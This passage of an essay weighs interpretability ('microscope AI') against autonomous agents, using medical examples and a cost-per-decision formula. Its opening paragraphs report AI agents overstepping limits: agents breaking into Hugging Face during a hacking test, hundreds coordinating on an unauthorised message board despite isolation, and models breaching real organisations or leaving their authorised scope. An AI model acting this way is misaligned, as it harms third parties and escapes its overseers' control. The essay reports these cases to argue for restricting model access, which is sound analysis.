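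The harm agents can do also became clearer in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

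These incidents embarrassed the developers and delayed their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The 2019 comparisons covered how much slower people with microscopes would be than agents, but a company doesn't benefit from its agent's speed if it can't release the agent.

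That narrows the gap, but probably not by much, because a delay of weeks or months is small if extracting and applying knowledge by hand takes years. Some of the burden also falls on others, such as Hugging Face, so a developer has less reason to consider it. The companies responded with tighter controls and pauses, but did not give up on agents.

The incidents are also a stronger argument for restricting what models can do than for reading their internals. A model without access to a network or other tools can't break into a company, whether people ask it questions or study its activations. Someone worried about another Hugging Face attack could therefore ask such a model questions and check its answers, which is easier than reading knowledge out of its activations. A microscope has a special advantage when an answer might mislead and nobody can check it well enough. But if a model can mislead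 people in its answers, they also need some assurance that its internals aren't misleading, and no interpretability tool yet provides that.

### Decisions that are few and important

Hubinger's point that microscopes suit a few important decisions applies well to medicine. A drug company choosing which of five compounds to take into a large clinical trial might spend several years and hundreds of millions of dollars on that trial. If its scientists first spend three months finding out why a model favours one compound, the delay is small by comparison.

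An explanation is also more useful in such cases. Suppose the model favours a compound because the patients in its data who took something similar were younger. Its prediction may be accurate for the data but useless for the trial. Scientists who see only the prediction might not notice, but if they find that the model relies on age, they can correct for it. They need to understand only the few factors that matter most to one decision, not the whole network. The Alzheimer's study looked for this kind of information and got an answer specific enough to test.

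People can also test what they read out of a model and act only on what passes. A hospital could check whether the 11 measurements in Goodfire's formula are useful in a new group of patients, and it wouldn't need to know how Pleiades works. If the finding is wrong, the test should show that before anyone relies on it for a diagnosis. When an agent acts on what it has learned, people can't test that knowledge first unless somebody makes the agent wait.

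A formula like this might even extend microscopes to decisions that people make very often. Hubinger had worried that it would cost too much to involve a person in every small decision. But researchers need to extract a rule only once, and an ordinary program can then apply it as many times as necessary:

cost per decision = cost of extracting the rule ÷ number of decisions + cost of applying it

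If it cost $5 million to find and validate a blood test, and doctors used it a million times, the research would add $5 to the price of each test. People would understand the rule behind the test and could examine it before automating it, which would be much safer than having a program act on insights nobody had read.

The approach works only for knowledge that fits into a rule simple enough to write down. Eleven measurements of fragment length fit into such a rule, but so far AlphaZero's sense of when to give up a queen does not. People also cannot run trials for some important decisions, such as how to respond to a military threat. Understanding a model's reasons would help greatly with these decisions, but people would have the least opportunity to check that they had understood correctly. Predicting a rival's choices may also require the model to do the kind of search that Hubinger wanted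 to exclude. The best early uses are therefore likely to be in sciences such as medicine, where the stakes are high, the decisions are few, and an experiment can show whether people have read the model correctly.
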